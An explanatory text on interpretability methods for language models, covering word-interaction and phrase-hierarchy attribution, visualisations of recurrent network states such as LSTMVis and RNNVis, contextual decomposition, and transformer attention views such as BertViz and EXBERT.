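Interactions depend heavily on the target score. If the logit without "gripping" and "funny" is 0, the probability of "positive" in a two-class model is 0.5 with neither word, 0.881 with one and 0.982 with both. The formula gives 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28. The words were independent in logits, but in probabilities they seem to weaken each other's effect, because the probability has little room left to rise. Logits are therefore safer for finding interactions, unless the question is about the probability itself.

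A single heatmap shows interactions poorly because it cannot indicate which coloured words belong together. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (2023) describes a tool that deals with this by letting the user select a token and view a heatmap of its interaction scores with every other token.

### Redundant words

Group removal is most useful when several words supply the same evidence. Suppose a classifier gives these positive-class logits to versions of an invented review that calls a film "superb" in its opening sentence and "wonderful" in its last:

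| Version of the review | Positive-class logit |
|---|---|
| Both words present | 4.0 |
| Only "superb" present | 3.8 |
| Only "wonderful" present | 3.7 |
| Neither word present | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out gives "superb" a contribution of 0.3 and "wonderful" 0.2, so both would be almost white in a heatmap. But removing both words lowers the logit by 3.5. The interaction is 4.0 − 3.8 − 3.7 + 0.5 = −3.0, which is negative because the words duplicate each other's effect. In "not bad", the interaction was positive because the phrase scored higher than we would expect from its words' separate effects.

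A search for pairs can miss important words in the same way. If the review also called the film "brilliant", and any one of the three words were enough for a high score, removing any two would change the score little. The tool would have to remove all three to detect their effect. Reviewers often repeat their verdict many times in a long review, so leave-n-out with a small n can miss the main reason for a prediction.

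Shapley values handle repetition better because they also measure a word's effect when the other words are absent. In the two-word example, the values are 1.8 for "superb" and 1.7 for "wonderful". Both words would then be strongly coloured, but a reader could not tell from the colours that either word alone would have been enough.

### Building phrases from words

Another way to limit the number of groups is to build phrases in stages and display them as a hierarchy. The bottom row shows the separate words, higher rows show longer phrases, and the top row shows the whole text. A 20-word sentence has 210 unbroken stretches of one or more words, but a tree that joins two neighbouring groups at a time contains only 39 of them. A reader can follow the colours upwards to see where the sentiment changes.

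Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), the method in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, builds a hierarchy of phrases, starting from single words. It scores each word with contextual decomposition, which splits a network's internal values into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a remainder. It then takes the highest-scoring words, tries adding one neighbouring word to each, and ranks the longer phrases by how much the score changed. It repeats this until every word is in the hierarchy. In an illustration with "not very good", "very" and "good" first form a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" makes it negative. The change in score includes the new word's own contribution as well as any interaction with the phrase, so a word that contributes a lot on its own can join a phrase early even if the two do not interact.

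The paper uses the display to diagnose a review that an LSTM wrongly classified as positive. The network correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The mistake appeared only in the row where the two phrases joined. A developer would learn from this that the network scores each phrase correctly but weighs them badly against each other, which scores for individual words would not reveal.

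Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class then tested the displays by trying to pick the more accurate of two models from explanations of a few predictions. On film reviews, the weaker model was a copy of the LSTM with 25% of its weights scrambled, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. The students did better than chance only with ACD and with plain contextual decomposition, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. The results for text therefore support scoring by contextual decomposition, but do not establish that the hierarchy helps. The students also ranked ACD highest for helping them trust a model, although people can trust a display that does not faithfully reflect the model.

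### Scoring a phrase apart from its context

To show how two phrases combine, a tool needs a score for each that excludes the other's effect. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) show in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that contextual decomposition and ACD fail to provide this, because their formulas let the surrounding words affect a phrase's score. Plain removal has the same problem. It can give a negative score to "interesting" in "not interesting" and to "favorite" in "used to be my favorite". The hierarchy would then start with "interesting" as negative, so it could not show "not" turning a positive score negative.

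Jin and colleagues' sampling and occlusion method (SOC) measures a phrase's average effect across many contexts. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", it replaces the words around "very" with plausible alternatives from a language model, then compares the classifier's scores with "very" present and with padding in its place. It repeats this with other alternatives and averages the differences. In their experiments, they drew 20 samples of the ten words next to the phrase, which takes 40 classifier runs per phrase. Scoring all 39 words and phrases in the tree for a 20-word sentence would take about 1,560 runs, slightly more than an exhaustive search of groups of up to three words.

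SOC therefore leaves out much of the immediate context when it scores a phrase, and restores it when phrases combine. This is useful to a reader who wants to know how "not" changes "interesting", but less useful to an editor, who needs to know what "interesting" contributes in this particular sentence.

To test the scores, Jin and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which includes human sentiment ratings for phrases as well as whole sentences. They calculated the correlation between these ratings and each method's phrase scores:

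| How the method scores a phrase | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with padding in the original sentence | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Gives the classifier only the phrase | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |

SOC had a clear advantage on BERT but almost none on the LSTM, where classifying the phrase by itself did equally well. The test also assumes that a good explanation agrees with human ratings. If a network treats "not bad" as negative, an explanation that accurately shows this mistake would lower the correlation. BERT classified 92% of full sentences correctly and the LSTM 82%, so the assumption is reasonable on average, but not for the errors that developers most want to understand.

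Classifying a phrase by itself takes little computation but can be misleading, as a further experiment by Jin and colleagues showed. They trained an LSTM to mislabel isolated words while keeping its usual accuracy on full sentences. Scores from isolated phrases then had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings, while SOC's correlation stayed above 0.55. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained to mislabel isolated words, but they rarely encounter isolated fragments, so they may treat a fragment differently by itself than in a sentence.

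### Splitting a text at its weakest joins

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, build the hierarchy from the top down. Their method, HEDGE, calculates the interaction between the two sides of every possible cut in the text, then cuts where the interaction is weakest. It repeats this on the resulting pieces until only single words remain, so words that interact strongly should stay together longest.

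HEDGE calculates the interaction with the four-term formula above. It uses the probability of the predicted class as the target score and replaces missing words with padding. Since an interaction can change with the surrounding text, HEDGE averages the result over versions of the text with neighbouring phrases present or absent. The published rule selects the lowest interaction, even when another is closer to zero. Redundant words have negative interactions, so the method tends to separate them early, and its hierarchy is unlikely to reveal repetition.

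For the phrase "a waste of good performance", LIME picked out "waste" and contextual decomposition picked out "waste of". HEDGE gave its highest score to "waste of good", which showed that the classifier was not treating "good" as praise. Chen and colleagues also compared two classifiers on a positive review containing "not a bad". BERT classified the review correctly, and HEDGE isolated "not a bad" as an important phrase at the first step. The LSTM classified the review as negative, and HEDGE's hierarchy showed that "not" had no influence on "bad" in that model.

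They argue that splitting works better than merging because merging starts at the word level, where the larger number of pieces makes errors in the interaction scores larger, and these early errors affect every later merge. In their example with "a waste of good", a merging version of the method did not join "waste" and "good" until the top row.

In their main numerical test, Chen and colleagues deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. With BERT on short film reviews, the average fall was 0.479 for HEDGE and 0.464 for leave-one-out. On longer reviews from IMDB, the film database, the average falls were 0.411 and 0.335. However, Chen and colleagues took the word scores from the bottom row of the hierarchy, so the test compares ways of scoring single words, not phrases. Leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when they deleted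 fewer words.

Nine crowdworkers also tried to guess an LSTM's predictions on 100 reviews after seeing only each method's top word or phrase. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD. HEDGE's lead over the single-word methods, LIME and leave-one-out, is small for a study this small. When the workers saw HEDGE explanations of BERT instead, their guesses matched only 75% of the time, although BERT was the most accurate classifier.

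HEDGE scores each phrase by the classifier's output on that phrase alone, so the experiment with mislabelled words is a reason to be cautious about its colours. *PE* (2024) also points out that HEDGE, which considers only unbroken phrases, neglects interactions between separated words. It notes that a later method without this restriction is slow, and proposes a faster way to build text hierarchies.

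### GrammarSHAP and MOXIE

A parser can supply the phrases for a hierarchy directly. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca et al., 2022) uses a constituency parser, which divides a sentence into nested phrases instead of linking individual words. In "a dull film with great songs", it would identify "great songs" as a phrase inside "with great songs". GrammarSHAP treats each selected phrase as a single unit and estimates its Shapley value with an adapted KernelSHAP that replaces absent phrases with mask tokens.

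Grouping words into larger units makes the calculation much smaller. If a parser divides a 20-word sentence into five phrases, there are only 32 combinations to consider instead of more than a million. Mosca and colleagues report that their method identifies more fine-grained contributors, especially in sentences with contrasting sentiments. The five phrase scores don't separate the contributions within each phrase, so the method has to move down the parse tree to find out whether "great" or "songs" was responsible. It also relies on how the parser groups words, as a dependency-based search does.

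In *Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words*, Kumar, Dixit and Shah (2021) introduce MOXIE, a method that learns how words influence a classifier in context. They object that most explanation methods give scores without any way to test or improve the method itself. MOXIE is meant to predict importance scores, the effects of changing the text, and biases that the classifier has learned. Users can check such predictions. For example, if MOXIE predicts that replacing "dull" with "slow" will make the classifier label a review positive, a user can make the replacement and run the classifier.

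Kumar and colleagues evaluated MOXIE's reliability and efficiency on sentiment analysis. However, a learned explanation has an extra source of error. MOXIE may give a word the wrong influence because it has learned the classifier's behavior badly, even if the classifier is behaving normally. Before relying on MOXIE's scores, users need to compare its predictions with how the classifier's output changes when the text is edited.

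### When a group scores highly because it is large

The main objection to measuring groups is that removing a large group may change the output simply because much of the text is gone. Removing five words from a ten-word review takes out half the text and may leave a fragment unlike anything in the training data. Pham and colleagues found that accuracy fell on heavily reduced texts, so this is a practical concern. Removing three words from a 200-word review is less disruptive, but a search for the largest change still favours larger groups. If every word supports the prediction and the effects add up, the three most influential words always change the output more than the two most influential.

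Chance adds to the problem because a 20-word sentence has 57 times as many triples as single words. The largest effect among the triples would tend to be higher even if all the effects were random noise. Ranking triples only against other triples removes the unfair comparison between sizes, but the top-ranked triple may still reflect only noise.

Comparing each group with random groups of the same size gives a more informative baseline. A tool could remove 100 random triples from the text, one at a time, and subtract their average effect from the effect of the chosen triple. If removing "not", "really" and "good" lowers the score by 3.0 and removing a random triple lowers it by 0.4 on average, the difference is 2.6. This takes only 100 extra runs for each group size. The random groups should contain similar kinds of words, since removing three adjectives will have a much larger effect than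 removing "the", "of" and "a". The tool should also compare the triple with groups that keep its strongest word and replace the other two, because one word can account for most of a group's effect. The experiments of Chen and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues do not include these controls.

A size penalty is cheaper. The tool subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each word:

$$\text{score}(G) = c_G - \lambda\,|G|$$

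With $\lambda = 0.5$, "superb" and "wonderful" together score 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5. If adding "film" raises their joint effect to 3.9, the three words score 3.9 − 1.5 = 2.4, so the tool keeps the pair. The penalty is the smallest gain that justifies another word, but it has no natural value. The tool returns to single words if the penalty is too high and collects irrelevant words if it is too low. Chen and colleagues used a simpler limit in their study with crowdworkers. They capped phrases at five words because HEDGE and ACD could select very long phrases as the most important.

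The interaction formula also corrects for size to some extent, since a group of independent words has an interaction of zero however large it is. It doesn't correct for the damage that removing words does to the text. If a classifier still works with one word missing but becomes unreliable with two missing, that unreliability will show up as an interaction. Filling the gaps with sampled words might help, but Jin and colleagues considered this for long phrases and found no evidence that it improved their results.

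Chen and colleagues test the phrase that HEDGE ranks as most important by scattering its words at random through the rest of the sentence and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class falls. With BERT, the average fall was 0.124 on short reviews and 0.103 on longer ones. With the LSTM, the falls were 0.020 and 0.050, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 for phrases that ACD selected. Missing text cannot explain these results, because all the words are still there. But the shuffled sentences are ungrammatical, and the test needs a comparison with equally long phrases chosen at random. It would also miss redundant words such as "superb" and "wonderful", which are still praise in any position.

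Of these controls, size-matched groups address the objection most directly, and they take little computation compared with the search. A display that presents a large group as influential should at least show how much the score changed when the tool removed random groups of the same size.

### Interactions in large language models

A long prompt contains too many groups of words to test them all. *SPEX* (2025) describes a choice between methods such as LIME and Shapley values, which handle many inputs but ignore interactions, and earlier interaction methods, which consider every group up to a chosen size. Its own method assumes that only a few interactions matter and aims to find them without trying every group.

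The idea is to treat the model's output as a function of which parts of the text are present. A Fourier transform rewrites such a function as a sum of terms, one for each possible group, and the size of each term is its coefficient. For a text of two words, the coefficient for the pair is

$$\frac{F(\text{both}) - F(\text{first only}) - F(\text{second only}) + F(\text{neither})}{4}$$

which is a quarter of the interaction, or 0.875 for "not bad". A text with n parts has $2^n$ coefficients. If nearly all of them are close to zero, a sparse Fourier transform can find the large ones from a relatively small number of model runs. SPEX uses the results to build a simpler function that approximates the model. The parts can be tokens or whole sentences, so a user could look for interactions between sentences in a long prompt.

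The interactions that SPEX identified agreed with human annotations on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. This is encouraging because the relevant facts often lie in different sentences, which a dependency parser would not connect. The method will work less well if a model's output depends on many small interactions. It also has to run the model on texts with many parts missing, so the concern about unnatural inputs remains.

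*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) instead estimates interactions from inside the model, using the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. These measure how the slope for one input changes as another input changes. For the "not bad" formula in the earlier worked example, $F(a, b) = -0.5a - 2.0b + 3.5ab$, the second derivative with respect to both words is 3.5, exactly equal to the interaction. In a real network the match is only approximate, because second derivatives describe small changes near the given text, while removing a word is a large change. They can also be close to zero where the score has levelled off, as it does with redundant words.

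HETA is for models that generate text one token at a time. It combines the second derivatives with measurements of how information flows through the attention layers to the target token and how much masking a token changes the model's predicted probabilities. It gives each token a score, so interactions affect the colours, but the display does not show which tokens interacted.

Explanations also differ in which tokens they can group. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts methods that can combine tokens from any positions with a 2023 method that measures interactions between whole spans of text. Arbitrary groups can capture more of what a model does, but a reader may struggle to interpret three scattered word fragments. Two complete phrases with a line between them are easier to read, though they may include words that had no part in the interaction.

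## Following context through a recurrent network

A recurrent network carries information about earlier words forward in its state. An analyst who records the state after every word can see which words changed it and how long each change lasted. Most displays of these changes date from 2015 to 2019, when LSTMs and similar networks were still common in language technology.

An LSTM has two state vectors. The cell state $c_t$ works as its longer-term memory, and the network computes the hidden state $h_t$ from it at each step. Each position in these vectors is a unit, so a network with 650 units has 650 numbers to plot for every word.

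### Colouring a text by one unit

The simplest display colours each character or word by the value of one unit at that point. It looks like the heatmaps described earlier, but the colour shows the unit's state, not the word's contribution to the output.

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured the text from red to blue according to $\tanh(c)$, which maps a unit's value $c$ to between −1 and 1. One unit tracked line length, starting high on each line and falling slowly until the line break. Other units switched on inside quotation marks, code comments or the parentheses after an "if", and one became more active as the code was indented further.

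An LSTM can carry context further than its training directly covers. The quotation unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the error signal travelled back through at most 100 characters during training. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. They also found that some forget gates, which control how much of a unit's old value survives, were almost always above 0.9, so these units lose very little from one character to the next.

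Researchers have to search for these units, and hand-picked examples can make a network look more orderly than it is. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, made the search more systematic by listing the contexts in which each unit was most active. In a network that predicted pictures from captions, the top contexts for one unit all mentioned several foods. They then coloured a caption according to that unit's value, which was modest at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes".

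A plot can also fit more than one explanation. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) reports a unit whose activity appeared to depend on the length of an expression, but a unit could produce a similar curve by tracking something else that grows with length. Even a clear pattern doesn't prove that the network uses the unit. To test the quotation unit, an analyst could hold its value at zero and check whether the network still predicts closing quotation marks correctly.

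### Searching for a pattern with LSTMVis

In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) describe a browser-based tool that lets the user start from a phrase instead of a unit. It draws every unit as a line across the text, and the line's height shows the unit's value. They had tried a heatmap with one row per unit, but it drew attention to neighbouring rows, even though the order of the units is arbitrary.

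Suppose an analyst suspects that some units track noun phrases. She selects "a little prince" and sets a threshold $\ell$, such as 0.3. The tool then finds the units that stay at or above the threshold throughout the phrase:

$$S_1 = \{\,k : h_{t,k} \ge \ell \ \text{ for every word } t \text{ in the phrase}\,\}$$

She can narrow this set by raising the threshold, or by requiring the units to be below it just before "a" and just after "prince". The tool then searches the whole dataset for other passages, computes the same kind of set $S_2$ for each, and ranks them by how many units the two sets share. It shows the top 50 matches and can colour their words by part of speech or another annotation. If most matches are noun phrases, the hypothesis has some support. If they have nothing in common, she can revise or drop it.

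Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested parentheses, where they knew the right answer. When they selected the start of a fourth-level passage, the matches were other fourth-level passages of various lengths. They then tried it on an LSTM with 650 units trained on newspaper text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, though they began with different words. Selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases.

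They acknowledge that the tool cannot confirm such a hypothesis, so they investigated it outside the tool. They computed the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated dataset and plotted the sets in two dimensions, where the two types of phrase formed separate groups. This is much better evidence than 50 matches for one phrase, but it shows only that the states differ between the two types, not that predicting the next word requires the difference.

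Single units with a clear meaning were rare in models trained on text, apart from those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They were easier to find in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some units switched on at the start of a common progression and off when it resolved. The tool also helped a genomics researcher debug a model by showing that one layer used very few of its units.

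The website had about 19,500 page views in 300 days, but only around 10% of users tried the demo, and most of those used only the datasets from the introductory video. These figures measure interest in the tool, but not whether it led people to correct conclusions about their models.

### Grouping units and words with RNNVis

In ordinary text, a single word usually changes almost every unit, and a single unit responds to many words. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, dealt with this by grouping both. Their tool, RNNVis, records how much the state changes each time a word $w$ occurs and averages the changes over all $n_w$ occurrences:

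$$\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

A clustering algorithm then groups words with the units they change most. The screen shows each group of units as a block of small squares and each group of words as a word cloud. Coloured lines link strongly related groups.

The averages describe a word's typical effect, so they hide the influence of context. To show that influence, RNNVis draws a small bar chart, or glyph, for each word in a sentence the user enters. Each bar represents a group of units. Its height shows how active the group is, a coloured tip shows how much the current word changed it, and a marker above shows how much earlier information remains.

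Ming and colleagues used these glyphs to compare "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with "The staff is not helpful, though I love the food". The network was a sentiment classifier with 50 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. At "though", its state moved much further in the negative direction in the first sentence than in the second. The network had not yet processed the clause after "though", so the difference must have come from the words before it. A heatmap of contributions to the final classification would not show when this change happened.

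The word clouds also led an expert to a fault in the training data. Strongly negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, so the team counted the reviews in the dataset and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the classifier, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, and the missing words appeared in the negative cloud.

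RNNVis compared two language models and found that a simple recurrent network changed its state more at each word than an LSTM did, which might help to explain why LSTMs retain information for longer. But the comparison used the LSTM's cell state and the simple network's hidden state, which are on different scales, so the sizes of the changes are weak evidence on their own.

Four people with machine learning experience then reviewed the tool. All four correctly guessed which of two GRU classifiers performed better, but random guessing would have produced this result 1 time in 16. Nobody did the same task with a simpler display for comparison. The reviewers said they could understand the charts after an introduction, though one had at first mistaken the groups of units for different layers of the network.

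### The omission score

Kádár and colleagues measured a word's importance by how much the network's final state changes when the word is left out. For a sentence $S$ and the same sentence without its $i$-th word, $S_{\setminus i}$, the omission score is

$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{\text{end}}(S),\; h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

The cosine compares the directions of the two vectors. The score is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Unlike leave-one-out, this method needs no target score, which helps when the output is a whole picture or sentence. However, the score does not show whether a word raised or lowered a particular output, and it also counts changes in the state that have no effect on the output.

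Kádár and colleagues applied it to a model with two GRU networks that shared their word embeddings and were trained on the same image captions. One predicted features of the picture from the caption, and the other predicted the caption's next word. In one caption, "pizza" had the highest score in the picture network. The full caption retrieved a photo of a pizza, but the caption without that word retrieved a photo of a table with dishes that looked like salad.

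In the picture network, nouns had the highest scores, followed by adjectives and then verbs, while words such as "the" and "of" scored low. Scores in the next-word network were more even, and prepositions and determiners mattered relatively more. The low scores for verbs suggest that predicting pictures is a poor way to learn what verbs mean.

To check whether each word simply had a fixed importance, Kádár and colleagues tested how well the scores could be predicted from the word alone. The word explained 48% of the variation in scores in the picture network and 38% in the next-word network. Adding grammatical role and position improved the predictions, which is evidence that context affected the scores. Several nouns scored high as the subject of a sentence but low as the second item in a pair, as "baby" is in "a cow and its baby". Most nouns also scored low when they modified another noun,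 as "clock" does in "clock tower". "Water" was an exception, probably because water skiing and water balloons look very different from other skiing and balloons.

In the network that predicts the next word, words near the end of the caption mattered more, as we would expect when the final state is what changes. In the picture network, words at the start mattered more, and captions usually name the main objects first.

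Leaving out a word can also damage a sentence's grammar. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) found that removing words did poorly in an experiment on grammatical agreement, and suggested this damage as the reason.

### Deriving contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition, which ACD uses to score the phrases in its hierarchies, doesn't alter the sentence. Murdoch and colleagues derived it for LSTMs by carrying a phrase's contribution to each state through the network separately from the rest of the state.

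At each step, an LSTM updates its states as follows:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the proposed new content, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state survives, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much reaches the hidden state. The symbol $\odot$ means that the vectors are multiplied unit by unit. Each gate depends on the current word $x_t$, the previous hidden state and a fixed bias $b$. The input gate, for example, is

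$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The other gates have the same form, and $g_t$ uses $\tanh$ instead of $\sigma$.

The aim is to write both states as sums, with $\beta$ for the phrase and $\gamma$ for everything else:

$$c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

All four parts start at zero. At each step, the current word counts towards the phrase if it is in the phrase, and otherwise towards the remainder.

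The functions $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ then cause a difficulty, because $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$ is not the sum of $\tanh(y_1)$ and $\tanh(y_2)$. Murdoch and colleagues solve this with the same averaging over orders that defines Shapley values. With two inputs, the share of $y_1$ is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If both inputs are 1, each gets a share of 0.482, and the shares add up to $\tanh(2) = 0.964$. A similar method splits each gate into a phrase part, a remainder part and a bias part, such as $i^\beta$, $i^\gamma$ and $i^b$.

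Multiplying the gates out gives 15 products. The method assigns to the phrase only the products that involve the phrase alone, or the phrase and a bias:

$$\beta^c_t = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^\beta \odot g^\beta + i^\beta \odot g^b + i^b \odot g^\beta$$

The other ten products go into $\gamma^c_t$. They include every product of a phrase part with a part from outside the phrase. The method then divides $\tanh(c_t)$ into two shares in the same way and multiplies each share by the whole output gate to get $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$.

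After the last word, the logit for class $j$ is $W_j h_T = W_j \beta_T + W_j \gamma_T$, and $W_j \beta_T$ is the phrase's contribution. The calculation needs the network's weights and has to be repeated for each phrase, but it requires no retraining.

### What it found about negation

In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues also tested longer phrases whose sentiment opposed that of the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, compared with 0.61 for the gradient method, 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

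To study negation, they searched the Stanford Sentiment Treebank for short phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They calculated each interaction as the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of the negation word and the phrase it negates. The interactions formed two distinct groups, one for negations that made a phrase positive and one for those that made it negative. When they used leave-one-out instead, the groups overlapped around zero. The separation they found with their own method is good evidence that the LSTM had learned to treat the two kinds of negation differently.

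Researchers can also use the vector $\beta_T$ to compare phrases by meaning. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", but in the networks that Li and colleagues trained in 2015, "not bad" was closer to the negative words.

### The choice behind the mixed terms

The formulas do not determine whether a product of a phrase part and an outside part belongs to the phrase. Suppose, in an invented example without biases, that one unit has these values:

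| | From the phrase | From other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New content | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The unit adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the cell state. Murdoch and colleagues would credit the phrase with the product of its two parts, 0.30, and the remainder with −0.14. Splitting the mixed products equally would give the phrase 0.26. A third rule could also credit the phrase with its own content when other words opened the gate, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the 0.30 and gives 0.40. All three divisions add up to 0.16, so we can't tell which is right by checking the total.

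Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) argue for the third rule in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, a study of grammatical agreement. In "The boys near the car greet", only "boys" determines the form of the verb, but the words in between affect when that information is needed. The original rule would assign this effect to the remainder. Jumelet and colleagues also object to always putting the bias first in the order, which gave Murdoch and colleagues better results, because it gives the biases a larger share. Averaging over all orders instead changed their exact numbers but not their conclusions.

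Their rules showed that plural verbs depended strongly on a plural subject, while singular verbs depended much less on a singular one. The network seemed to treat the singular as a default. An analyst who looked only at its correct predictions would miss this asymmetry.

Saphra and Lopez (2020) report in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up* that a phrase's score and the remainder added up to their LSTM's logits with an average error below 0.001%. They warn that this figure does not measure errors in how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions. For instance, changing words outside the phrase can still change the phrase's score, although the method is meant to assign such effects to the remainder.

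They nevertheless used the method to measure how strongly two words interact, by comparing the part of the state attributed to both words together with the sum of the parts attributed to each alone. Among pairs of words the same distance apart in the text, those farther apart in the parse tree generally interacted less. This gives some support to the parser-guided searches described earlier, at least for LSTMs.

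The choice of rule also affects how much we can conclude from the example "used to be my favorite". The method excludes the products between "my favorite" and the words before it, so the positive score for "my favorite" is partly a result of how the method defines the score.

Arithmetic can test these methods because the correct scores are known. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that contextual decomposition gave the expected scores when an LSTM added two numbers but failed when it subtracted one from the other, which requires the network to track their order. Gradient times input passed both tests. The networks were tiny, so the result may not hold for language, but it is a reason to compare contextual decomposition with another method before relying on it.

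### Recurrent models in 2025 and 2026

LSTMVis and RNNVis are now mainly of historical interest. Strobelt and colleagues found their line plots hard to analyse as a whole beyond about 500 units, and RNNVis could handle around 2,000. Yet the problem of following context through a single state has returned with state-space models such as Mamba, which also update a state token by token and use less memory and time than transformers on long texts. In simplified form, a layer of such a model computes

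$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $y_t$ is the layer's output. There is no $\tanh$ between one state and the next, so the output is a sum with one term for each earlier token. The term for token $j$ is

$$C_t\, A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j x_j$$

This is easier to split than an LSTM's state, but the individual terms still depend on context. In Mamba, the matrices depend on the tokens, so the words between $j$ and $t$ affect how much of token $j$ remains at $t$, much as they do through an LSTM's forget gates.

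*LaTIM* (2025) introduces a token-by-token decomposition for two versions of Mamba, which lets researchers measure how tokens affect one another inside the model. It rewrites Mamba's computation so that researchers can apply techniques designed for attention in transformers. *MambaLIFT* (2026) presents an attribution method for VMamba, a vision model, and cites an earlier method called MambaLRP. These methods are closer to contextual decomposition than to the unit plots of 2015, because they assign parts of a computation to particular inputs.

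## Following context through a transformer

At every layer of a transformer, each position can use information directly from many others. An analyst therefore has no single state to follow from word to word, and tools for these models usually show links between positions instead. Attention weights are the easiest links to show because the model already computes them.

An attention head multiplies each position's hidden state by three sets of trained weights to get a query, a key and a value vector. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, with which position $i$ draws on position $j$, depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

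$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and $z_i$ is the head's output for position $i$, a weighted sum of the value vectors. The weights for each position $i$ add up to 1.

### Attention views and the questions they answer

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, an open-source tool that displays these weights at three scales. Its attention-head view shows where each position draws from in a particular head. The text appears twice, side by side, with lines joining the tokens, and thicker lines mark larger weights. In one GPT-2 head, every word draws on the word before it, while in another the weight spreads almost evenly over the earlier words.

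Vig used this view to look for gender bias. He gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". GPT-2's continuations implied that "she" was the nurse and "he" was the doctor. In one head, "She" gave a large weight to "nurse", while "He" gave more weight to "doctor". This head may be a source of the bias, but testing that would require altering it and running the model again.

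The model view shows the attention pattern of every head as a thumbnail in a grid, which helps the user decide which heads to open. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so the grid contains 384 thumbnails for each text. Someone studying how BERT compares two sentences can look for thumbnails with a cross-hatched pattern, which indicates links between the sentences.

The neuron view shows why a head produces its attention pattern by breaking the match between a query and a key into separate products, one for each element of the vectors. Vig examined a head whose attention weights decreased with distance from the current token. The queries were almost the same for every token except the first, so the content of the text hardly affected the weights. A few vector elements accounted for most of the decrease.

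BertViz shows where a position draws information from, but not what that information is. *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) addresses this by adding a search similar to the one in LSTMVis. The user selects a token at some layer, and the tool finds the 50 tokens in an annotated text with the most similar vectors. Histograms summarise the grammatical roles of the matches.

Their example masks "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". At layer 1, the vector at the mask resembled those of punctuation marks and words like "the". Some verbs appeared among the matches at layer 5, and verbs dominated from layer 6. At the last layer, BERT's candidates for the gap included "see", "hear" and "breathe". The user can also search by the attention heads' output. At layer 5, the heads' combined output already matched verbs, and in 18 of the 50 matches the heads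 drew most on the verb's direct object. No single head showed this pattern, so a user who inspected the heads one by one would have missed it.

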